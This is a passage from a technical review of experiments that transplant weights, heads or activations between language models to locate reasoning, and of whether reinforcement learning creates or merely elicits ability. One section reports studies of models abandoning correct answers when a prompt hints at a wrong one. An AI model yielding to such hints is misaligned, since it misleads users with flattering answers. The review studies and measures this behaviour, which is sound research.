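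Their explanation is that Llama translates its input into something close to English in the first layers, works on it in the middle and translates it back in the last layers. In an earlier experiment that fits this account, they restored the first five and last two layers of the mathematics experts to their original weights, and the gain in mathematics survived. However, training had hardly changed the first half of those experts, so restoring the first five layers barely altered the weights. Restoring the last two layers is more informative, because training had changed them considerably and the gain survived without those changes.

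This is the best evidence so far for a separation between language and mathematics, but it concerns a narrower kind of fluency than Shao and Wu's work does. The experiment shows that *additional* skill in Swahili and in mathematics can come from different depths. The middle layers came from a model already fluent in English, so they may still help produce coherent text. The training was also very light, with learning rates of at most 0.0000002, so the experts stayed close to their common ancestor. Distilled reasoning models have moved much further from theirs and write far longer answers.

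Swapping middle layers can also transfer behavior unrelated to mathematics. Shin and Hwang built similar hybrids with middle layers from a model trained on English safety examples. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the language experts gave unsafe answers to 53.9% of harmful requests on average across four languages, compared with 31.5% for the hybrids. Together with the medical result, this suggests that middle layers can carry many kinds of fine-tuning. Successfully swapping in those layers from a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that they are specialized for reasoning.

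Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, looked for a similar division between seeing and reasoning. They mixed the weights of LLaVA, a vision-language model, with those of language models trained on mathematics, weighting the mathematics model at 10%. With one model, Dart-Prop, accuracy on mathematical questions about images rose from 25.4% to 28.9%, while accuracy on general image questions fell from 51.7% to 48.7%. Answers to geometry and algebra problems grew to more than 2.5 times their original length.

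Chen and colleagues then restored the original weights one layer at a time, separately for attention and feed-forward blocks. Undoing LLaVA's visual training in the early layers hurt performance on general image questions most. In the mixed model, restoring LLaVA's original weights hurt mathematics from about layer 5 upward. They summarize this as perception in the early layers and reasoning in the middle and late ones, but layer 5 upward is most of a 32-layer model. When they disabled individual layers, nearly all mattered more for mathematics after mixing than before. The evidence supports a concentration of visual skill in the early layers better than it supports a compact location for reasoning.

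### Layers that mattered before reasoning training

A layer may be essential for mathematics even if reasoning training didn't change it. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed all the weights of one layer at a time in models from the Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B families. Each family included a base model, an instruction-tuned model, a distilled model and a model trained by reinforcement learning.

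The same layers were critical for mathematics in all four versions. They were layer 23 of 28 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama, again counting from zero. Removing them lowered mathematics accuracy by 60% to 80%, whereas removing a layer lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by at most 10% to 30%. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining determines which layers mathematics depends on, and that later training improves the model without changing which layers those are. The pattern is even more stable than they suggest. The distilled Qwen model descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so layer 23 remained critical through extensive mathematical training as well as distillation.

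Their results also include half of the double dissociation discussed earlier. Qwen models without layer 23 wrote mostly fluent text but failed at mathematics, while those without layer 1 could not write coherent text. As in Shao and Wu's damage test, mathematics performance may have fallen further only because the answers are longer.

The two questions have different answers for Qwen 7B. The region that Lee and colleagues found, layers 12–18, does not include the critical layer 23. They also tried copying layers 18–24, which do include it, from the distilled model. The recipient's score fell from 78.2% to 73.6% on MATH-87, but rose from 11.9% to 13.6% on AIME 2024 and from 10.0% to 10.6% on AIME 2025. The recipient already had a working layer 23 from pretraining, so replacing it with the donor's version added little, even though removing it would have severely damaged the model's mathematical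 ability.

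## Moving selected weights, heads or activations

A part of a model can be essential to an ability without containing what later training added, as layer 23 of the Qwen models shows. Scoring many small parts separately can help distinguish these two roles. It also reduces guesswork in module swaps, because a measurement determines which weights to move. Other experiments copy a signal that one model has computed into another model while it runs, without moving any weights.

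### Scoring individual heads and neurons

Sun and colleagues designed Weight Patching to find the weights that give a tuned model an ability its base lacks. They tested it on instruction following in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. The instructions came from IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model complied, for example by avoiding commas or answering entirely in capital letters.

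They considered written answers too unstable for judging such small transplants, so they measured an internal signal. For each layer, they ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between the residual vectors at one token position. They then kept the layer whose average difference, $v$, did most to make the base model follow the instruction when they added it there. Let $F(M,x)$ be the similarity between $v$ and model $M$'s residual vector at that point for prompt $x$. The score of a head or neuron $c$ is

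$$E(c)=\operatorname{mean}_x\left[\frac{F(A_{c\leftarrow B},x)-F(A,x)}{F(B,x)-F(A,x)}\right]$$

where $A$ is the base model, $B$ is the tuned model, and $A_{c\leftarrow B}$ is the base model with only $c$'s weights from $B$. The prompt never changes, so any change in the signal comes from the transplant. A score of 1 means that one transplant restores the whole signal.

Testing every neuron separately takes days, so Sun and colleagues also used a gradient approximation:

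$$F(A_{c\leftarrow B},x)-F(A,x)\approx\sum_{p\in c}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F(A,x)}{\partial\theta_p}$$

Each weight's change, $\Delta\theta_p$, is multiplied by the signal's sensitivity to that weight in the base model. One backward pass gives all the sensitivities. The table compares the two methods on the same three GPUs.

| Model | Exact scores for all neurons | Approximate scores | Overlap of the top 1,000 neurons |
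|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

The approximation treats each weight's effect as proportional to its change and adds the effects up. This assumption fits some important neurons poorly. When Sun and colleagues disabled a fairly small set of high-scoring early neurons, instruction following collapsed abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the collapse. They therefore use the approximation to shortlist candidates and the exact score to confirm them.

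### Producing a signal and collecting it

Sun and colleagues compared these scores with those from activation patching. In their version, both models read the same prompt, and the base model keeps its own weights but receives the output that a head or neuron computed in the tuned model. For the capital-letters task, the weight scores were highest for neurons in early layers, while the activation scores were highest for attention heads in middle layers.

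The two tests can give different results. For example, suppose an early neuron produces a signal of strength 1 in the base model and 5 in the tuned model, and a later head passes the signal on unchanged in both.

| Copied into the base model | Resulting signal |
|---|---|
| The neuron's weights | 5 |
| The neuron's output | 5 |
| The head's weights | 1 |
| The head's output | 5 |

Copying the head's output makes the head look decisive, even though training never changed its weights, because the head collects a signal that the neuron produces. Disabling the head would also remove that signal, so damage tests can't distinguish producing the signal from collecting it either. This is another reason for caution about Shao and Wu's damage results, though not about their o_proj swap, which moved weights.

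The Llama results fit this pattern. Disabling a few of the high-scoring heads sharply reduced instruction following. Restoring those heads alone recovered little of it, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The high-scoring heads also attended more to the instruction's tokens than the same heads did in the base model. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons produce the signal, middle heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into words.

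The comparison favors neurons, however, because the transplant moves all of a neuron's weights but omits a head's key and value projections. If training changed a head's value projection, the transplant misses that change, which could explain part of the contrast between neurons and heads. Every head in Llama-2-13B has its own keys and values, so a complete transplant would be possible there.

Sun and colleagues also searched for the neurons whose weight changes best supplied each of the 20 top heads with its input. For the best-matching head in the 3B model, these neurons overlapped by 54% with those selected by weight score, averaged over six tasks. The average over all 20 heads was 35%. This supports the idea that the selected neurons supply the heads with input, but the evidence is not independent, because both calculations multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same internal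 signal and would tend to agree anyway.

Scoring parts one at a time also misses interactions between them. If some of a gain comes only from changing two parts together, neither part's score includes it.

#### Using the scores to build models

Restoring only the top 5% of head and neuron weights recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' instruction following. However, the components differed between instruction-following tasks. The 2,000 early neurons that Sun and colleagues selected for one task usually helped most on that task.

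They also used the scores to merge specialist versions of Llama-2-13B, giving each specialist more weight in the components where it scored highest. When they merged the coding and instruction specialists, 54.0% of answers met the IFEval criteria, compared with 40.3% after plain averaging. The instruction specialist alone scored 35.5%, so the merge did more than transfer its ability. The gain in mathematics was smaller. Merging the instruction and mathematics specialists gave 64.1% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 61.8% after plain averaging and 66.0% with a rival method.

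Sun and colleagues restricted their analysis to six IFEval tasks because the others gave signals too weak to use. Applying the method to reasoning would require a similarly reliable internal signal for it, which they have not established.

### Selecting reasoning weights by gradient

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, used gradients to select weights from a reasoning model. They calculated an importance score for each weight $j$,

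$$I_j=\operatorname{mean}_x\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the reasoning model's prediction error on worked mathematics solutions. A high score means that a small change to the weight has a large effect on the error. They then added the reasoning model's weight differences to a base model, but only for the weights with the highest or lowest scores.

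Qwen2.5-7B reached 83.18% on GSM8K when the lowest-scoring 10% of the weights were added, and 70.79% when a smaller share was added. Adding the highest-scoring weights made the model collapse. Yang and colleagues found the same contrast in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that reasoning is located mainly in low-gradient weights.

Their written account gives no score for the collapsed models or, more importantly, for the unmodified base. The full reasoning model scored 87.23%, and two other fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, one for safety and one for medicine, scored about 69.4%. The Qwen team's technical report lists Qwen2.5-7B at about 85% when the prompt includes worked examples. The larger addition brought no gain if the base model scored that high in this setup, but a real one if it scored about 69%.

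#### The simpler explanation

The contrast between low and high gradients doesn't require reasoning to be in either group. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the prediction error changes by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\sum_j\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_j}\,\delta_j$$

Weights with low gradients contribute little to this sum, so an experimenter can replace many of them safely. Replacing a few high-gradient weights without changing the weights around them can break the model. This fits Yang and colleagues' observation that a base model that already solved most GSM8K problems kept its score after the low-gradient addition but lost it after the high-gradient one. The formula is only a rough guide, because the gradients come from the reasoning model and the additions go into the base model.

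Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning models have smaller gradients than ordinary ones across their attention matrices. This doesn't support the conclusion about location, because it compares whole models rather than weights within one model. A model that has already learned to predict long solutions should have small gradients on such text wherever it stores the ability.

One of the paper's tests supports the simpler explanation. The complete method combines low-gradient weights from the reasoning model with high-gradient weights from a specialist, such as the safety model. It scored 86.28% on GSM8K, but only 0.15% without the step that selects reasoning weights. The safety model scored 69.42% with no reasoning weights, so their absence can't explain a score near zero. Removing the selection step must have damaged the model.

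DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not plain Qwen2.5-7B. Transplants from it into plain Qwen2.5-7B are therefore more likely to break, and any gain may come from the Qwen team's mathematics training.

On harder tests, the complete method gave mixed results. It solved 10 of 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 4 for the safety model and 18 for the reasoning model. On MATH-500 it scored 69.4%, below the safety model's 74.0%. Some of the scores need rechecking because the safety merge and the medical merge are different models but have identical results, to two decimal places, on MATH-500 and two science tests.

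The best test of the claim would be to reset the reasoning model's low-gradient weights to their base-model values. The model should lose its ability to reason if reasoning is located in those weights, but keep most of that ability if they are merely safe to change.

### Merging mathematics into vision-language models

*Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* describes IP-Merging, a method that selects weight matrices by comparing how a mathematics model and a vision-language model changed from the language model they were both trained from. For each matrix, the method finds the input direction in which each model's response changed most. It selects the matrix if the two directions are similar enough.

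In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method selected mostly feed-forward matrices in layers 17 to 31, plus a few matrices in layers 3 and 4. It selected few attention matrices. Each layer has four attention matrices and three feed-forward ones, so a random selection would have contained slightly more attention matrices than feed-forward ones. The researchers take this as evidence that deeper feed-forward blocks store most knowledge and reasoning skills.

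Selection helped on MathVerse, a test of mathematical problems with diagrams. LLaVA alone scored 11.3%. Adding the mathematics model's differences everywhere lowered the score to 9.8%, while adding them only to the selected matrices raised it to 13.4%. The full method, which also rescales the differences and projects them onto directions that visual training had changed, reached 15.3%.

However, similarity between the two weight differences may only show where a merge is safe. If both kinds of training changed a matrix similarly, the changes are less likely to conflict when added together. Selection would then favor the same matrices even if the mathematical skill were spread through the whole network. In a separate test on MathVista, rescaling and projection without selection raised accuracy from 25.2% to 26.7%, and adding selection raised it to 28.2%. About half of the improvement therefore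 did not depend on choosing particular matrices.

The gains were even smaller when the donor was a reasoning model. Merging DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B into InternVL3-8B, a stronger vision-language model, raised the latter's MathVerse score from 38.5% to 39.0%. The LLaVA result is therefore better evidence about transferring mathematical training to a weak recipient than about transferring long reasoning.

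### Swapping attention patterns between checkpoints

Experimenters can also copy activations between two versions of one model. In an early example from 2024, Prakash and colleagues did this with a base model and its fine-tuned versions to study entity tracking, the task of remembering which object is where. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

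*Many Biases, One Circuit* applies the idea to successive stages of training. It studies models that abandon a correct answer because the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers measured how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong option it names. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, two openly documented models, the final stage of reinforcement learning increased this effect by about 7.5 percentage points.

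To find where the increase came from, the researchers gave the same prompt to the checkpoints before and after that stage and recorded their attention proportions. They then ran each checkpoint with the other's proportions in six middle layers and its own weights for everything else. In the two directions, the swap moved the hint's effect 0.72 and 0.73 of the way to the donor's level in Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 of the way in OLMo. The models still answered correctly when there was no hint, so the swap did not generally disrupt them.

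#### The control that failed

The researchers decided in advance that the middle layers must transfer more than twice as much as the strongest control set. Tulu's middle layers did not meet this criterion, because two random sets of layers transferred between 0.63 and 0.74, about as much as the middle layers did.

Both sets included layer 17, which contains an attention head that strongly affects the answer. After noticing this, the researchers tested layer 17 alone, and it transferred 0.68 and 0.64. The middle layers and layer 17 together transferred 0.88 and 0.89, well below the sum of their separate effects, probably because the middle layers affect the answer partly through layer 17.

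In a second round of controls, the researchers drew 20 random sets for each model, leaving out layer 17 and the other layers they already considered important. None transferred as much as 0.3 in either direction. This supports a concentrated effect, but the researchers revised the control after seeing the first results and tested it on the same questions. The result also shows only that layers outside the known region matter little. Layers inside it other than the six middle ones could also be important.

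### Important heads whose weights barely matter

The same paper found heads that look decisive but don't store the difference between two models. In three tuned models, the researchers replaced the outputs of eight heads with the same heads' outputs on the prompt without the hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hint had changed, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads.

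They then copied the weights of the most important heads from the base model into a version of Tulu from an earlier tuning stage than the one used in the attention swap. If tuning had stored the tendency to give in to hints in these heads, the copy should have reduced it. But the model gave in on 81% to 82% of prompts after the copy, compared with 80% before. As in the Llama experiments, they moved only the query and output weights. A further test that also moved the shared keys and values gave the same result.

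Copying early weights in the other direction, from the tuned model into the base model, had a large effect. The base model followed the hint on 21% of prompts without any copied weights, 57% with only the feed-forward blocks of layers 0 and 1, and 90% with all of layers 0 to 11. The copied weights also made it better at answering in the chat format, which raised its accuracy without hints from 3% to 22% with the smaller swap and 72% with the larger one. The early layers may therefore have supplied the ability to use the format, which allowed the base model's existing tendency to follow hints to appear.

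### What each kind of swap can show

An activation swap shows where a difference between two models affects the computation, but not which weights cause it. The donor's attention proportions in layer 10, for example, depend on the computation in its layers 0 to 9. Reinforcement learning could therefore have produced the Tulu result by changing the six middle layers, the layers below them, or both. Copying only the query and key weights of those six layers between the same checkpoints would help distinguish these possibilities.

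An activation swap at the top of the network can succeed trivially. If the recipient gets the donor's final residual vector and both models have the same output head, the recipient makes exactly the donor's prediction. High recovery there is not evidence of where the ability is located. The donor must also run alongside the recipient throughout the swap, processing every new token even when the solution is long.

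A weight swap produces a model that works without the donor. If that model gains an ability, the transplanted weights were enough to add it to that recipient. But a swap can also fail because the transplanted weights are incompatible with the rest of the recipient. Swapping attention proportions largely avoids this problem because they have the same scale in both models. Weight swaps also can't detect any mechanism that training left unchanged, since copying identical weights does nothing.

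| | Activation swap | Weight swap |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | the result of the donor's computation on one text | the donor's stored weights |
| What success shows | the difference passes through this point | these weights can supply it in this recipient |
| Main risk | mistaking a collector for a producer | mistaking poor fit for lack of the ability |
| Can the result run without the donor? | no | yes |

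An experimenter could apply both tests to the output projection by running the distilled 1.5B model and its base on the same partly written solutions. One test would replace the base model's attention outputs with the distilled model's, and the other would copy only the o_proj weights. If replacing the outputs brought the base model's next-token predictions much closer to the distilled model's but copying the weights did not, the output projections would mainly be passing on changes from elsewhere. If copying the weights worked nearly as well, Shao and Wu's claim would have much stronger support in that pair.

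## Whether a swap moves an ability or triggers one

When a hybrid solves more problems than its base model, the copied weights may have added a skill, or they may have triggered one the base model already had. Researchers who study reasoning training call the first possibility acquisition and the second elicitation. If a donor's output projections merely make the base model approach problems differently, most of the ability is in weights that the swap did not change.

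### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that a model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p=0.1$ chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt usually fails, but 16 attempts succeed 81% of the time. A swap that triggers an existing skill raises $p$ on problems that the base model already solved occasionally, so the base model catches up when it gets more attempts. A swap that transfers a new skill should also help on problems that the base model almost never solves, and the swapped model should stay ahead even when the base model gets more attempts.

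| Measure | If the swap triggers an existing skill | If the swap transfers a new skill |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | the hybrid leads at small k and the base model catches up | the hybrid still leads at large k |
| Hard problems | few gains where the base model almost always fails | gains there too |
| Answer length | often rises | often rises |
| A good prompt or opening word | gives the base model much the same gain | gives a smaller gain |

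*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the trained model can solve at least one problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts. With ordinary sampling, hardly any training could meet this standard, because a language model gives every token some probability and would eventually write any solution by chance. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, instead asks whether a model produces correct solutions often enough to find one in a feasible number of attempts. Even that is hard to rule out, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average still has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts.

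### What an opening word can do

A trigger can be as small as two tokens. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answers and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a period with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". This opening raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. A similar opening raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

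Reinforcement learning made these openings much more common; in Olmo, the probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same opening, the trained and untrained models made similar predictions for the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues also edited the base model's weights just enough to make it favor the opening, and this gave a similar gain in accuracy.

That edit shows how a module swap could be misinterpreted. Any copied matrix that made these two tokens the usual opening could raise Olmo's score by more than 30 points, even if the model does its mathematics elsewhere in the network. An experimenter who saw the hybrid reason might conclude that the matrix holds the reasoning.

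The openings work because of what followed them in the training data. "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning solutions that Olmo saw late in pretraining. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated the training, opening with "Chicken" raised accuracy to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% after training on the original data.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

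An opening word helped a smaller model less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then ran both models together on the same text, using the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else.

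| Method | Average accuracy | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's token wherever the two models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the 90.5% figure runs from 77% to 109%, so the mixture may have recovered the whole gain. The mixture's answers all began with "Alright", so comparing it with the second row isolates the effect of the later tokens. They added 5.2 percentage points, which was most of the gain on this test.

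The base model may have needed substantial help, even though only 4% of the tokens were borrowed. The mixture's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens, and correcting 250 words of a student's solution would help the student a great deal. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. In those answers, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary content words, and only 2.6% were opening words, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re".

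Like an activation swap, this method needs the trained model at every step. The result shows that the two models differ at few points in the text, but it doesn't show that the base model has what it needs to choose well at those points. The base model's uncertainty was a good guide to where the two models' predictions would differ most, but when Zhang and colleagues used its top token at the points of disagreement, they recovered less than a third of what the trained model's later tokens added.

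*Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes a similar exchange in both directions, so the base model's tokens are also put into the trained model's answers. This second direction tests whether the trained model depends on its own token choices, much as restoring old weights tests whether it depends on its new weights.

### What the base model reaches with more attempts

Zhang and colleagues also estimated pass@k from hundreds of answers to each problem.

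| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Mixture with 4% borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model nearly doubles the base model's accuracy with one attempt but has no lead with 256, as elicitation predicts. The mixture scores highest of the three with 256 attempts. Its lead over the trained model is probably real (95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model could be chance. The mixture seems to combine most of the trained model's accuracy with more of the base model's variety. A module-swapping hybrid might do the same, so a hybrid that beats both parents with many attempts does not necessarily have a skill that neither parent had.

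Some of the 18 points that the base model gained between 64 and 256 attempts may be due to luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. If every attempt on the problems still unsolved after 64 attempts were a random guess, guessing would account for about 10 of the 18 points. The scores reflect only final answers. Qu recommends reading a sample of the successful solutions to estimate how many reached the right answer without valid reasoning.

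*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossing for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, which would be a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

A second study bears more directly on the output-projection swap because it used the same recipient, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that this model answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterward. They then gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem. It solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. On many of these problems, the original model had therefore failed only through bad luck or because always picking the most likely token led to a wrong answer.

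The same explanation could account for the four extra AIME problems that the o_proj hybrid solved. It still needs testing, because AIME problems are much harder than those in GSM8K.

### Reasoning or answer format

Du and colleagues also show that part of a gain may come from answer format. They scored an instruction-tuned 1.5B model before and after a short run of reinforcement learning. The strict score, which counted only correct answers in the required format, rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The lenient score, which ignored format, rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so the model had mostly learned to format answers it could already reach.

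Their main method was to train one sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, on activity from all stages of training. They kept it fixed so they could follow the same features throughout. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic operators, line breaks and the starts of new steps. Adding these features to the base model's activity raised its strict score to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's, though the gain was mainly in formatting.

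Adding the reasoning itself to the base model was less successful. Removing a small set of arithmetic features from the trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, so the model needed them. Holding the same features at a high level in the base model raised its accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with the 34 points gained in training.

Adding worked examples to the prompt worked almost as well as reinforcement learning on easy problems, but not on harder ones. Before reinforcement learning, the examples raised the model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model scored without them. On MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore recovered 97% of the gain on the easier test and 36% on the harder one. If a swapping experiment uses only easy problems, researchers could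 conclude that the swap transferred a skill when it only triggered one the model already had.

### Distilled donors are a different case

Most of this evidence comes from models trained with reinforcement learning, but the donors in the main swapping experiments learned by distillation. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared the two training methods in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

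For each pair of models, the researchers sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, then trained a steering vector to push the base model toward each kind. The base model wrote the solutions, and at tokens where the two models disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. If this was enough to match the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps and had failed only to use them at the right times.

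| Pair | Base model, MATH-500 | With steering | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| 1.5B, distilled | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| 8B, distilled | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| 32B, distilled | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

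Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the four distilled ones. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length, accuracy fell below the base model's. Both 32B models started from Qwen2.5-32B, so a better base model can't explain the difference between them. The paper's title therefore fits reinforcement learning much better than distillation. A distilled model may imitate some steps that its base model can't produce.

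Shao and Wu swapped output projections in the distilled 1.5B pair. Steering recovered almost nothing in that pair, so a simple push is less likely to produce most of the donor's ability. If the o_proj hybrid's gain held up under repeated testing, this would count somewhat in favor of transfer.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be a poor way to capture what distillation changes. Their scores for this pair are also unusually high. The distilled model reached 93.4% within 2,048 tokens, compared with the published 83.9%, and the base model scored about 15 points more than in the standardized comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Differences in prompts and grading may explain the higher scores. Even if the distilled model had scored the published 83.9%, steering would have closed only 9% of the gap.

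### Training that adds an ability

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create a new ability comes from puzzles that no model could have seen. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for a discontinued computer game in which players sort robots by the colored patterns they carry. In one family of these puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after training.

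Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, because a model that never succeeds never receives a reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. When they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The original model had failed all 12,800 of its attempts, and even a success rate of 1 in 4,000 would normally have produced at least one success in that many. So even if the original model had parts of the skill, sampling more answers was not a practical way to combine them.

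Qu examined this kind of assembly in a simpler task. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly but solved no held-out problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning then helped only Gemma-3-1B, which had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems beforehand. When Qwen3-1.7B was first trained on 100 examples that combined the operations, reinforcement learning raised its pass@64 from 18% to 48%. With 300 examples, its pass@64 was already 89% before reinforcement learning, which then mostly improved pass@1.

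The same training method can therefore expand the range of problems one model can solve but only make another more reliable, depending on each model's initial ability. Other experiments fit this account. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), adding easier versions of a task to the training let a model learn a version it could not originally solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a little guidance from a teacher model raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. A search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, though sixteen attempts are too few to show the limit of what the base model can solve.

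The amount of training may matter too. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Since this score ignores format, they interpret the rise as a modest gain in reasoning. But their scores correspond to 120 problems, and a difference that large between two samples of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. They didn't report whether the original model could solve the additional problems if given repeated attempts.

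### Length and hesitation

Longer answers and frequent hesitation are the most visible signs of a reasoning model, and experimenters often use them to judge whether a swap has worked. Hu and colleagues show that both can appear or disappear largely independently of accuracy.

They began with one of the sparse adapters they had added to their 7B hybrid. On an AIME problem, the adapted model reached the correct answer, 70, and then predicted "Wait" as the next word. The researchers traced this prediction back through the adapter, mainly to two groups of features. One group promoted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and the other responded to fixed formatting markers in the prompt. They found no sign that features for checking or doubting the answer contributed to the prediction.

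In the whole adapter, 4,812 features belonged to the first group and 811 to the second, together 2.4% of the total. Hu and colleagues added only these features to the plain hybrid, and in a second experiment removed them from the full adapter.

| Model | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Plain hybrid | near 0 |
| Plain hybrid plus the formatting features | 0.2 |
| Plain hybrid plus the hesitation-word features | 1.5 |
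| Plain hybrid plus both groups | 8.2 |
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Full adapter without either group | 0.5 |

Each group had little effect without the other. With both, the hybrid's answers showed hesitation more often than the fully adapted model's, and they became longer. The researchers give no accuracy for this version, so there is no evidence that it reasoned better.

Removing both groups from the full adapter cut the average answer by more than half, from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy was unchanged on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests. That is 18 fewer correct answers in 300 attempts, which is probably not due to chance. Some of the extra writing may therefore help on the hardest problems, although the other three tests did not require it.

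Forcing a model to hesitate can lower its accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues made their base model write "Wait" whenever it began a new heading right after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under another rule, all 282 answers with six or more forced uses of "Wait" were wrong, although the trained model used the word almost six times per answer on average. These counts don't show where the word appears, and the trained model presumably uses it where a check is useful.

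Output length alone doesn't show whether a swap moves an ability or triggers one, either. Some openings that Wang and colleagues tried made Olmo write about twice as much as the best opening did, but lowered its accuracy below the unmodified model's. The best opening lengthened answers from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but it also gave the highest accuracy when the researchers cut all answers off at the same length, for cutoffs from 1,000 tokens upward. The longer outputs of the o_proj hybrid could therefore reflect a transferred skill, an effective trigger or a change of style.

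### A protocol for separating the explanations

The first step, before building a hybrid, is to compare the base model with the donor. If the base model catches up at large k, as Qwen3-4B-Base did, the donor shows no new ability by pass@k, so pass@k can't show that a swap transferred one. The swap may still help locate the weights that make existing skills more reliable.

The experimenter then draws several hundred answers per problem from both parents and the hybrid. With $n$ answers to a problem, $c$ of them correct, the standard estimate is

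$$\mathrm{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

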